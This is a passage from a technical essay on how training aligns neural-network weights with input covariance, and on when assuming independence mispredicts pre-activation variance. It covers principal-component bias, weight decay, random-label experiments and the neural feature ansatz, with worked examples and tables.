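The ratio starts at its highest value, 3.13, and falls as the other components catch up. It ends at 1 only because the bᵢ are equal. If b₁ were 0.3 and the others 1, the ratio would start at 2.6 and end at 0.35, so the prediction would go from far too low to almost three times too high. Such targets are plausible, since Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, note that the best linear classifiers for their images often have larger weights along the lower principal components.

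Real training starts from random weights, which adds a term w₀ᵢ exp(−λᵢt) to the solution. This term decays fastest along the high-variance components, so what remains is largest along the low-variance ones. The ratio of true to predicted variance therefore depends on the size of the initial weights as well as on the data. In the example, with a random start of variance 0.1 per weight, the average true variance at t = 0.25 is 2.4 times the average prediction. With a random start of variance 1, the two effects happen to almost cancel and the ratio is 1.01.

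### What makes the alignment last

In this example, the alignment disappears if training runs long enough. In practice, people often stop training early, when performance on held-out data stops improving, which leaves in place whatever alignment exists at that point.

Weight decay has a similar effect but doesn't depend on when training ends. It adds a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, so the final weight along component i is bᵢλᵢ/(λᵢ + γ). A high-variance component keeps most of its weight, while a low-variance one loses most of it if γ is much larger than λᵢ. With every bᵢ equal to 1, the final ratio is 2.83 for γ = 4, 2.12 for γ = 1 and 1.17 for γ = 0.1. These ratios are close to those for early stopping at t = 1/γ, the stopping time Ali and colleagues use to compare the two methods.

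Weight decay also removes the random initial weights. In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) show that for a linear classifier the initial weights shrink by a factor of 1 − ηγ at every step, leaving only a weighted sum of training inputs. If ηγ is 0.0001, less than 1 per cent of the initial weights remains after 50,000 steps. They also prove that, in networks with smooth activation functions, training with weight decay can settle only where the weights are proportional to the negative gradient of the loss without the decay term. Each weight matrix is then a sum of error signals times inputs. In a deep linear network, every hidden layer's matrix ends up with rank one.

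Too little data can make the alignment permanent even without a penalty. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that gradient descent from zero weights converges to the shortest of them, which lies in the span of the examples. If the only example has coordinates √8, 1, √0.5 and √0.5 along the four principal components, a typical draw from the distribution, then the learned weight vector is a multiple of that example. The ratio is therefore 2.62 whatever the label and however long training continues.

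*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a mechanism for hidden layers late in training. Gradient noise expands the weights along the directions of the layer's inputs, while weight decay shrinks them. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the lengths of the input and gradient vectors hardly vary, the paper proves that WᵀW is proportional to the average of xxᵀ at a local minimum where these two effects balance. For mean-zero inputs, that average is Σ, and the ratio in the four-dimensional example is again 2.62. The same theorem makes WᵀW proportional to the average outer product of the loss gradients at those inputs, so the output's sensitivity to each direction could equally be the cause.

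Ziyin and colleagues don't expect the balance to hold perfectly in every layer. Its conditions can all hold only if the weight updates have zero variance, which training on small batches generally doesn't achieve. Where the proportionality fails, they predict power laws between the matrices. Nearly all the positive exponents they measured were between 1/3 and 3. If WᵀW were proportional to Σ raised to such a power, the ratio in the example would be between 1.55 and 3.19. A negative exponent is also possible and would make the independence prediction too high.

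### A small change to a wide layer

The examples so far have few weights, and training changes all of them substantially. In a wide layer, the learned part of the weights can be tiny compared with the random part and still account for most of the variance.

The simplest learned change is a rank-one matrix, s·auᵀ, where a and u are unit vectors. It responds to a single input direction, u, and distributes the response over the neurons in proportion to a. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate that when one direction of the data has extra variance, one step of gradient descent on a very wide linear network adds a rank-one term, aligned with the target, to the table of similarities between a layer's representations of the training inputs. For a given step size, the term is 5 times as large in the second layer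 and 14 times as large in the third as it is in the first. They build on a 2022 result by Ba and colleagues that one step in a non-linear network with a single hidden layer adds a rank-one spike to the first layer's weights.

For a linear network with one output, the error signals that reach the first layer during the first step are all multiples of the same vector, so the sum of the terms exᵀ is a single outer product. If the initial output is close to zero, the direction u is the direction of Σb. Suppose there are 1,000 input directions, one with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1, and the target depends equally on all of them. Then 91 per cent of the squared length of Σb lies along the high-variance direction.

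Take a layer with those 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons. Its random weights have variance 1/1000, so their squares sum to about 1,000, and tr(Σ) is 999 + 100 = 1,099. Before training, the total variance is about 1,099, which matches the independence prediction. Suppose training adds a rank-one matrix with singular value 5 along the high-variance direction, spread evenly over the neurons.

- The sum of squared weights rises by 5² = 25, or 2.5 per cent, so the prediction rises to 1,025 × 1,099/1,000 = 1,126.
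- The true total rises by 25 × 100 = 2,500, to about 3,600.

The predicted variance is less than a third of the true variance. A ReLU neuron with the average true variance of 3.6 has a mean activation of about 0.76, while the prediction gives 0.42.

Inspecting individual weights might not reveal the change. If the high-variance direction is spread evenly over the 1,000 inputs, each weight moves by only 0.005, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the random weights. A singular value of 5 would stand out, because the largest in the random matrix is about 2. But even an addition with singular value 2 would raise the total variance by 400, or 36 per cent, but the sum of squared weights by only 0.4 per cent.

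Covariance propagation avoids this error if it starts from the right Σ, but the learned change makes its activation step less accurate. All the neurons now respond to the same input direction, so the typical magnitude of the correlation between two of them rises from about 0.1 to about 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, Wu and colleagues' one-term approximation makes the covariance of the two activations 19 per cent too small, and at −0.7 it makes the covariance's magnitude 30 per cent too large. The first omitted term is always positive, so the errors have the same sign for every pair and can add up in the next layer.

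### Principal-component bias in trained networks

Hacohen and Weinshall call the faster learning of high-variance directions principal-component bias, and prove that it carries over from linear regression to wide deep linear networks early in training. In a network with L layers and learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance from the best solution along the j-th principal component by about 1 − ηd_jL, where d_j is the component's eigenvalue (here the sum of squares of the data along it). Adding layers speeds up learning but doesn't change the order in which the components are learned.

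To test this, they trained ten five-layer linear networks, 1,024 neurons wide, to tell cats from dogs in small images. They multiplied each network's weight matrices into a single matrix and tracked its weights along the principal components of the images. Weights along the larger components approached their best values sooner, and the differences between the ten networks also shrank sooner along those components. The same happened in linear convolutional networks.

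As a control, they whitened the images, transforming them linearly so that the variance was the same in every direction. The bias disappeared, and the weights grew at similar rates in all directions. This is good evidence that input variance caused the order of learning in the linear networks, because whitening removes the differences in variance but no information that a linear network could use.

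The evidence for non-linear networks is weaker. Hacohen and Weinshall could not directly track the networks' weights along each component, so they ignored the non-linear steps and multiplied the remaining matrices together. The bias appeared mainly among the higher components and early in training, while many of the lowest components hardly changed. In another test, they trained 100 non-linear convolutional networks on ordinary images but tested them on images reduced to their top principal components. With 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then declined. With 100 or 1,000, it kept rising for longer. The networks evidently relied on the top components at first and on others later.

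Linear and non-linear networks also learned individual images in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85. When Hacohen and Weinshall whitened the data, separately trained linear networks no longer learned the images in very similar orders. Whitening had a much smaller effect overall on the non-linear VGG-19 network, although it halved the agreement on the fastest-learned fifth of the images. Something other than input variance must determine most of the order in which non-linear networks learn images.

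These experiments measure the network's overall response to its inputs, which is the product of all its matrices, so they don't show that each layer's weights align with that layer's inputs. The proof relies on each entry of the first layer's WᵀW staying close to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, but the error in the predicted variance can still be large. In the wide layer above, if the high-variance direction is spread over all the inputs, the learned addition changes each entry of WᵀW by only about 0.025 but more than triples the total variance.

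*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to take linear models seriously as a guide. It compares how the predictions of many networks changed as they learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. The predictions of linear and non-linear networks followed similar paths, and all stayed close to a low-dimensional surface. Two dimensions captured about 71 per cent of the structure of the distances between models, and 50 captured 98 per cent. For linear regression, the paper shows that the number of dimensions depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the data fall off, how large the initial weights are relative to the true ones, and how long training lasts. The same quantities control the ratio in the four-dimensional example. However, the comparison of deep networks covers only predictions, and two networks can make similar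 predictions with differently aligned weights.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a preference for high-variance features in networks trained on images of coloured digits. In its data, 90 per cent of the digits 0 to 4 are red and 90 per cent of the digits 5 to 9 are green. Colour accounts for more of the variance than digit shape does, and the networks learn it first. But colour also predicts the correct class nine times out of ten, so variance isn't its only advantage.

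### High-variance directions that don't matter to the task

Braun, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment*, remove that advantage. They study a network that sums the squares of its pre-activations. The target is the square of the input's component along one direction, and an irrelevant direction has extra variance. If the variance is 11 along the irrelevant direction and 1 everywhere else, then in their equations the squared weights along the irrelevant direction grow exponentially at 3.7 times the rate for the useful direction. The growth stops when the irrelevant direction contributes about a third of the average target output. The useful direction then slowly takes over.

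The average output of this network is exactly its total pre-activation variance, so the same equations determine how wrong the independence prediction is. With 300 inputs and small initial weights, the ratio starts at 1, rises to roughly 6 and ends at 0.97. An estimator could be accurate before and after training but fail badly during it.

The return to 1 is not guaranteed. Braun and colleagues also ran simulations in which the variances followed a power law and the useful direction had one of the smallest variances. With gradient descent, the weights stayed nearly perpendicular to the useful direction throughout the run.

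The optimiser also affects the bias. Muon, a newer method used to train large language models, replaces each layer's gradient matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but equal singular values. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised version, spectral gradient descent, on a linear model in which each output depends on one principal component. Under spectral descent, all the components grow at the same rate until each reaches its final value. If the four-dimensional example has four such outputs instead of one, gradient descent gives the same total variances as in the table, while spectral descent keeps the ratio at 1 throughout. Both methods end at the same solution, so the optimiser matters most when training stops early.

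Noise from small batches may bring some of the bias back. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) argues that Muon learns all components in parallel only when it computes gradients from the full data set. The idealised method keeps only the sign of each component's gradient. With small batches, that sign is correct more often when the gradient is strong, so components with strong gradients are learned faster on average. The analysis assumes whitened data, in which components differ only in how strongly they relate to the target, so whether small batches also restore a preference for high-variance inputs remains open.

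## Networks trained on random labels

In the regression examples, the target influenced which input directions ended up with large weights. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues removed that influence in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) by training networks on photographs with randomly drawn class labels. A large network can fit such labels by memorising the photographs. Because the labels contain no information about the images, any systematic relation between the trained weights and the data has to come from the inputs.

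Most of their networks are convolutional, so the first layer applies the same small sets of weights, called filters, to every patch of an image. A patch of 3×3 pixels in three colours contains 27 numbers, so each filter has 27 weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the patches.

### A proof by mirror images

Let w be the weight vector of a randomly chosen neuron in the first layer after training, and let C be the average of wwᵀ over neurons and over many training runs with fresh data, labels and initial weights. For a single network with m neurons in that layer, WᵀW/m estimates C. Maennel and colleagues prove that C has the same eigenvectors as Σ if the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the initial weights have no preferred direction and the labels are independent of the inputs. This holds after any number of training steps and for any choice of later layers.

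The proof compares two training runs. In the second, every input and every initial first-layer weight vector has the sign of its component along the first principal component, u₁, reversed. Everything else is the same.

1. The second run's starting point is as likely as the first's. The Gaussian and the initial weights are both symmetric under this reversal, and since the labels are random, an input and its mirror image are equally likely to have any given label.
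2. The first layer uses its inputs only through the dot products wᵀx. The reversal changes the sign of both factors along u₁, so the dot products stay the same, and so do the outputs, the loss and the updates to later layers.
3. Each gradient step adds multiples of the inputs to the first-layer weights, so mirrored inputs produce mirrored steps. The second network's first layer remains the mirror image of the first network's throughout training.
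4. A trained weight vector and its mirror image are therefore equally likely. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights along u₁ and u₂, the average of w₁w₂ must equal the average of −w₁w₂, so it is zero.
5. The same argument works for every pair of components. C is therefore diagonal when written in terms of the principal components, which makes them its eigenvectors.

The first step would not hold for real labels. If photographs of ships tended to have positive components along u₁, their mirror images would not be equally likely to be labeled "ship".

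Maennel and colleagues say that the argument also covers momentum, weight decay, AdaGrad and Adam. This is doubtful for AdaGrad and Adam, because they usually rescale each coordinate separately, which guarantees that the second run stays a mirror image only if u₁ lies along a coordinate axis. The proof for convolutional layers also assumes that patches don't overlap and are independent of one another, which is not true of ordinary photographs.

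### The misalignment score

Measuring the angles between two sets of eigenvectors works badly when eigenvalues are close together. If a covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1.01, two samples from the same distribution can give eigenvectors that point in quite different directions. Maennel and colleagues instead measure how far C is from the nearest matrix that has the data's eigenvectors, using a distance based on how easily samples could tell the two matrices apart. If the eigenvalues of Σ are all different, this misalignment score is

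M = the sum, over all i, of [√((uᵢᵀCuᵢ)(uᵢᵀC⁻¹uᵢ)) − 1].

The term is zero when uᵢ is an eigenvector of C, because the two factors are then an eigenvalue and its reciprocal. Otherwise it is positive. If C is a 2×2 matrix with eigenvalues 4 and 1, the score is 0 when its eigenvectors match the data's and 0.5 when they are rotated 45 degrees from them. With eigenvalues of 1.1 and 1, the score at 45 degrees is only 0.002.

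The formula doesn't include the eigenvalues of Σ, so a layer scores zero whether its largest weights lie along the highest-variance component or the lowest. Weights with no preferred orientation also score zero, because their covariance is a multiple of the identity and every direction is an eigenvector of such a matrix. With a finite number of filters, sampling noise raises the score slightly. For example, 256 independent Gaussian filters of 27 weights score about 1.5 on average against any set of perpendicular directions, so a low score means little without a control.

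### Measurements on CIFAR-10

For the main measurement, Maennel and colleagues trained a network with one convolutional layer of 256 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 neurons. They trained it for 40 epochs on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with real labels and with random ones, and estimated C from the filters of a single run. They avoided data augmentation, which adds shifted or flipped copies of the images, because it gives the network information about which images belong together. As a control, they computed the score with a random set of perpendicular directions in place of the principal components.

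Throughout training, the score against the principal components stayed much smaller than the score against the random directions. The filters had therefore developed preferred directions, which aligned with the data's principal components. The same happened with real labels, which the proof doesn't cover. Maennel and colleagues' explanation is that a 3×3 patch is nearly independent of what the photograph shows.

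They also trained 70 wide residual networks, a much deeper design in which shortcuts carry activations past groups of layers, on random labels for 1,800 epochs. These networks had 5×5 filters, and taking 64 from each gave 4,480 filters in total. Individual filters looked irregular, but the leading eigenvectors of C resembled principal components of the patches or mixtures of two of them. The top two eigenvectors had similar eigenvalues, 0.019 and 0.017. Each was a nearly equal mixture of the same two principal components, which together accounted for 93 per cent of the first eigenvector's squared length and 95 per cent of the second's.

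Estimates of the weaker eigenvectors were much less reliable. The cosine between corresponding estimates from two separate groups of 30 networks was 0.97 for the first of the 75 eigenvectors, 0.81 for the tenth and 0.60 for the eleventh.

### Which directions get the large weights

Shared eigenvectors don't determine the error of the independence prediction. In the four-dimensional example, the aligned and reversed layers both have a misalignment score of zero, yet the prediction is too low for the aligned layer and too high for the reversed one.

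The error depends on τᵢ², the average squared weight along principal component i. A neuron's average variance is the sum of τᵢ²λᵢ, whether or not the eigenvectors are shared, and subtracting the independence prediction gives

true variance − prediction = d × the covariance of τᵢ² and λᵢ across the d components.

The prediction is too low if high-variance components tend to have larger weights, and too high if they tend to have smaller ones.

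Maennel and colleagues call the relation between τᵢ and √λᵢ the transfer function. In their experiments it generally rose and then fell, though either part could be missing. They trained fully connected networks on Gaussian inputs with random labels:

- With 10 inputs, whose variances ran from 1 to 1.9, the function only fell. The prediction would be too high, though by at most 45 per cent with variances so close together.
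- With 30 inputs, whose variances ran from 0.1 to 3, it rose and then fell.
- When they cut the first layer of the 30-input network from 2,048 neurons to 256, and the training set from 10,000 examples to 2,000, it only rose. The prediction would be too low.

On CIFAR-10, the function was less smooth but rose and fell in roughly the same way, for both real and random labels. Replacing the patches with Gaussian ones changed it little. Correlations between neighbouring patches changed it noticeably, and overlapping patches changed it more, so the assumption that patches are independent seems to matter more here than the assumption that they are Gaussian.

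They explain the shape informally. It rises because the network learns high-variance directions faster. But they suggest that training also reduces the weight of a direction that would otherwise dominate the output and obscure the others.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, derived a formula with the same rise and fall for a linear convolutional network with one hidden layer and small initial weights. It follows from the regression solution wᵢ(t) = bᵢ(1 − exp(−λᵢt)). Random labels still have a best-fitting weight vector, because any finite training set contains chance correlations between labels and inputs. The chance covariance along component i is typically proportional to √λᵢ. Dividing by the variance λᵢ makes bᵢ proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so that

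τᵢ² is proportional to (1 − exp(−λᵢt))²/λᵢ.

Early in training this is proportional to λᵢ, and at convergence to 1/λᵢ. In between, the weights are largest along components with a variance near 1.26/t, so the peak moves towards lower variances as training continues. For the example with eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives:

| Time t | Squared weight, λ = 8 | Squared weight, λ = 1 | Squared weight, λ = 0.5 | True variance / prediction |
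|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 2.62 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.29 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 0.60 |
| Convergence | 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.31 |

*Squared weights are relative to the one for λ = 8.*

The weights rise and then fall at both t = 0.5 and t = 1, but the prediction is 3 per cent too low at t = 0.5 and 67 per cent too high at t = 1. The same pattern can therefore occur with an error of either sign. If one component has most of the variance, the sign of the error depends mainly on whether that component's squared weight is above or below the average. In Maennel and colleagues' 5×5 patches, the first component had a variance of 12.3 and the second only 1.45.

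The formula describes an average over random labellings. Chowers and Weiss argue that a single network will be close to this average when there are enough patches, but the scatter in the chance correlations shrinks no faster than the correlations themselves, so one network's weights could differ from it considerably. The eigenvectors of WᵀW could also differ, because training in this linear model moves every filter by the same vector. The learned part of WᵀW therefore has rank one, and its main direction mixes all the principal components. The principal components become the eigenvectors only after averaging over many labellings.

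Non-linear networks nevertheless follow the formula fairly closely. Chowers and Weiss measured τᵢ along each component in the first layer of VGG11, a standard image classifier. The profiles for real and random labels had a correlation of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, a set of face photographs. The formula's correlation with trained networks was between 0.90 and 0.96 on most data sets, although Chowers and Weiss chose t to give the best match. These correlations count all components equally, whereas the error in the predicted variance depends mostly on the first component.

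Their measurements of the filters' outputs give some indication of whether the estimate is too high or too low. With random filters, outputs ten pixels apart had a correlation above 0.5, as raw pixels do, but training reduced it to about 0.2. The trained filters must put relatively less weight on the smooth patterns that dominate photographs, which makes an overestimate more likely.

Real and random labels give similar profiles only if the real labels are nearly uncorrelated with the patches. When Chowers and Weiss relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs by how strongly their patches varied along one chosen component, the correlation between the two profiles fell to about zero.

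### Deeper layers

The proof covers only the first layer. The inputs to later layers are activations, which are not Gaussian and depend on the labels through earlier layers' weights.

Maennel and colleagues tested deeper layers indirectly. In a network with three convolutional layers, they used the top 16 principal components of each layer's inputs as its initial filters, then trained the network on real labels. After 100 steps, its test accuracy was 43 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for a network with random initial filters and 39 per cent for one whose three layers had been pre-trained on random labels. Starting from the bottom 16 components gave 15 per cent. The top components are evidently a good starting point, but this doesn't show that training on random labels finds them. After 1,000 steps, training accuracy was 78 per cent for the pre-trained network and 68 per cent for the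 one that started from the top components, so pre-training probably helps in some other way too.

Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, used random labels to adapt the language model GPT-2 to images. They state the first-layer result for inputs from any distribution with covariance Σ. The mirror-image argument doesn't support a claim that broad, since a distribution can have covariance Σ without being symmetric. Their evidence from GPT-2 is mainly about accuracy, which doesn't show how each layer's weights relate to its inputs.

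Guth and Ménard (2024) provide more direct evidence in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, which compares the weights of image classifiers layer by layer. Networks trained on different sets of random labels had similar weight covariances up to about the fifth layer, so this structure must come from something other than the particular labels. But these covariances were mostly different from those of networks trained on real labels, with a similarity of about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is what a random rotation would give and 1 is the most that sampling noise allows. Random labels are therefore a poor substitute for real ones in deeper layers.

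These runs used data augmentation, so the inputs alone may not explain the agreement between networks trained on different random labellings. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that, with augmentation, networks trained on random labels learn useful features in all but their last layers. Guth and Ménard also compared weights with other weights, not with the covariance of the activations that the weights multiply.

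*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares the singular vectors of neighbouring weight matrices. In the middle layers of a multilayer perceptron, the strong output directions of one matrix came to match the strong input directions of the next. With real labels the match lasted throughout training, while with random labels it appeared and then faded. If the network were linear, a lasting match would tend to make the independence prediction too low. However, this comparison ignores the non-linear function between the matrices, which also affects the directions in which activations vary.

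## The neural feature ansatz

With real labels, the orientation of the weights depends on the task as well as on the inputs, because only some input directions help to predict the label. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed the neural feature ansatz to describe the resulting weights in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). An ansatz is an assumed form for an answer, which one then checks. Under this ansatz, each layer of a trained network stretches its inputs most in the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive.

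### The two matrices

One side of the ansatz is the weight Gram matrix WᵀW, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the neural feature matrix. The other side is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Let h be the input to a layer, and let f be the network's output as a function of h. The gradient ∇f(h) records how fast the output changes with each coordinate of h. Over n training examples,

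AGOP = (1/n) × the sum, over all examples p, of ∇f(hₚ) ∇f(hₚ)ᵀ.

For a unit vector v, the number vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared rate at which the output changes as h moves along v. The top eigenvector of the AGOP is therefore the direction of greatest sensitivity. If the network has several outputs, the AGOP adds up their outer products. The ansatz is

WᵀW ∝ AGOP^α,

where the power acts on the eigenvalues and leaves the eigenvectors alone. Radhakrishnan and colleagues first stated it without a power, which is the case α = 1. Most later work uses α = 1/2.

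The input covariance Σ does not appear in the formula. The data affect the AGOP through training and by determining where the gradients are evaluated. In a linear network the gradient is the same everywhere, so once training has fixed the weights, the AGOP doesn't depend on the input distribution.

### A proof for linear networks

Take a network with two layers and no non-linear function, f(x) = W₂W₁x. The derivative of its outputs is W₂W₁ at every input, so

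AGOP = (W₂W₁)ᵀ(W₂W₁) = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁.

Now suppose that the two layers are balanced, which means that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Substituting this into the middle of the product gives

AGOP = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

so W₁ᵀW₁ is exactly the square root of the AGOP, and the exponent is 1/2.

Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves the balance. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. Then W₁ changes at the rate −W₂ᵀG and W₂ at the rate −GW₁ᵀ. Both W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ therefore change at the rate −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂), so their difference stays constant, and remains zero if it starts at zero.

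When two layers are balanced, each scales a given input direction by the same factor. If the whole network multiplies that direction by 9, each layer multiplies it by 3. The corresponding eigenvalue is then 3² = 9 for W₁ᵀW₁ and 9² = 81 for the AGOP.

In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2026) extend the proof to L linear layers. Starting at the output, they use the balance condition to replace each layer's matrix with the previous layer's, until the AGOP becomes (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ. The exponent α is therefore 1/L, so no single value suits networks of every depth.

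Ordinary random initialisation is not balanced, and without weight decay the imbalance persists. With weight decay of strength γ, it shrinks over training time t in proportion to exp(−2γt). Tansley and colleagues use this to prove that W₁ᵀW₁ converges to AGOP^(1/L) from any starting point. Their bound on the remaining difference shrinks as exp(−2γt/L), which is slower in deeper networks. In their experiments, deeper networks also took longer to reach proportionality.

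### What sensitivity implies for variance

Since a layer's total pre-activation variance is tr(WᵀWΣ), the ansatz makes it proportional to tr(AGOP^α Σ). The ratio of the true total to the independence prediction becomes

d · tr(AGOP^α Σ) / (tr(AGOP^α) · tr(Σ)).

The ratio depends on how much the directions that affect the output overlap with the directions in which the inputs vary. The ansatz determines only the first set.

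A linear network with one output is the simplest case. Its gradient is a single vector, so any power of the AGOP is a multiple of uuᵀ, where u is the unit vector along the gradient. The ratio is then d times the share of the input variance that lies along u. Take the four-dimensional example again, in which Σ has eigenvalues 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5:

- If the target depends only on the first component, the ratio is 4 × 8/10 = 3.2.
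- If it depends only on the last, the ratio is 4 × 0.5/10 = 0.2.

The ansatz holds exactly in both cases, but the independence prediction is less than a third of the true variance in one and five times the true variance in the other. Evidence for the ansatz is therefore evidence that the weights depend on the task. This is a reason to distrust the independence prediction, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is too high or too low.

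When the number of input dimensions d is large, a direction needs very little of the total variance to exceed the average share of 1/d. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish planes from trucks after adding a small star, within a box of 7×8 pixels, to the corner of every 96×96 image. The star was gold on the trucks and black on the planes, and the network learned to rely on it alone. If 30 of the star's input values switch together between two levels, and each has the variance of an average input value, then the variance along their common direction is 30 times the average over all directions. A layer that responded only to the star would have 30 times the variance predicted by assuming that its weights are independent of the data.

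The AGOP also describes the current network, which can differ from the target. When a balanced two-layer linear network starts from very small weights and learns a target that depends equally on all four components, the ansatz holds exactly throughout training, yet the ratio falls from 3.13 to 1, as it did for a single neuron. Early in training, the network's sensitivity itself reflects the variance of the inputs.

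Depth adds another complication. Suppose a linear network has four neurons in every layer and four outputs, and its AGOP has one eigenvalue of 16 and the rest equal to 1.

| Most sensitive to | Layers | Exponent | Ratio at first layer | Ratio at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 2 | 1/2 | 1.94 | 4.24 |
| First component | 4 | 1/4 | 1.44 | 5.32 |
| Last component | 2 | 1/2 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
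| Last component | 4 | 1/4 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

*True total variance divided by the estimate from assuming independence at every layer.*

A deeper network spreads its preference over more layers, so the first layer's error is smaller. But if the preferred component has high variance, the errors multiply and the final estimate is worse.

Balance also aligns the weights of one layer with the outputs of the previous one, even when the input data have no preferred direction. If the inputs have identity covariance, the first layer's outputs have covariance W₁W₁ᵀ, which equals W₂ᵀW₂. The variance estimate is exact for the first layer, but the second layer's strongest directions are those in which its inputs vary most. In a balanced linear network with a single output, every weight matrix has rank one. If the hidden layer has 1,000 neurons, the true output variance is 1,000 times the independence prediction.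 Covariance propagation would give the exact variance here.

### Measured correlations

To test the ansatz, researchers treat the two matrices as lists of entries and compute either a Pearson correlation or a cosine similarity, which does not subtract the mean. A value of 1 means the matrices are exactly proportional.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and other networks on CelebA face photographs. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, adapted the ansatz to convolutional layers by taking gradients with respect to patches. They tested it on standard image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, tested it in fully connected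 layers of width 512.

| Source | Network and data | Layers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Five hidden layers, 121 tabular tasks | Each layer | Median above 0.85 |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Four CelebA tasks | First | 0.97 to 0.998 |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Width 64, one CelebA task | Second to fifth | Above 0.78 |
| Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues | AlexNet and VGG13, ImageNet | Every convolutional layer | Above 0.9 |
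| Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Average over layers | 0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues | Multilayer perceptron, MNIST digits | Average over layers | 0.74 ± 0.13 |
| Tansley and colleagues | Two to five linear layers, then a ReLU | First | 0.83 to 1.00 |

*The last row gives cosine similarities with AGOP^(1/L), computed for the linear part of the network. The two rows above it use the square root of the AGOP.*

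These figures are far above chance. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues put the correlation between unrelated directions at width 512 at no more than about 0.04. The correlations in the ImageNet models were also lower before training. An experiment on a lipstick classifier suggests that the AGOP identifies what the network uses. Both matrices emphasised the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test photograph with one person's lips, accuracy fell by 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes instead reduced it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance.

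In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the initial weights before computing the Gram matrix, so the high correlation describes only what training added. The variance depends on the whole of W. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, training added a rank-one matrix with singular value 5 to random weights. If the output is sensitive only to the learned direction, the Gram matrix of the addition is exactly proportional to the AGOP, but the full WᵀW has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the AGOP.

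Cosine similarity can also be high without any learning. In one of Tansley and colleagues' five-layer networks, it was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards. It can also come close to 1 when weight decay has not removed the initial imbalance. In a run with very weak weight decay, the similarity was 0.97, even though the formula for the imbalance implies that training removed less than half a per cent of it.

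A similarity of 0.9 also does not determine the variance. For example, in four dimensions, the AGOP power could have eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 1 along the principal components, while WᵀW has 0.84, 1, 1 and 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.9. With the usual Σ, the ansatz implies a ratio of 0.27, but the true ratio is 0.91. The discrepancy lies almost entirely along the first component, which has 80 per cent of the input variance.

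*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) adds that the similarity depends on the initialisation, architecture, data and training procedure. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found higher correlations in narrower networks and in networks whose weights started near zero. Wide networks with large initial weights change relatively little during training, so the independence prediction should work best in the networks where the ansatz is weakest.

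### Why gradient descent produces the correlation

The chain rule gives a simple relation between the two matrices. Let gₚ be the gradient of the output with respect to a layer's pre-activations on example p. Since the pre-activations are Wh, the gradient with respect to the layer's input is Wᵀgₚ. Averaging the outer products gives

AGOP = WᵀKW, where K is the average of gₚgₚᵀ.

The ansatz compares WᵀW with WᵀKW, where K is the covariance of the gradients gₚ, computed without subtracting their mean. K measures how sensitive the output is to each combination of neurons. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) use this comparison to trace the origin of the ansatz. They call the table of dot products gₚ·g_q, for all pairs of examples, the pre-activation tangent kernel.

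If K is a multiple of the identity, the ansatz holds with α = 1 for any W. One of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' theorems is a case of this. It assumes Gaussian inputs with identity covariance and random, infinitely wide later layers. It holds for any first layer, trained or not, so it can't explain how training creates the correlation.

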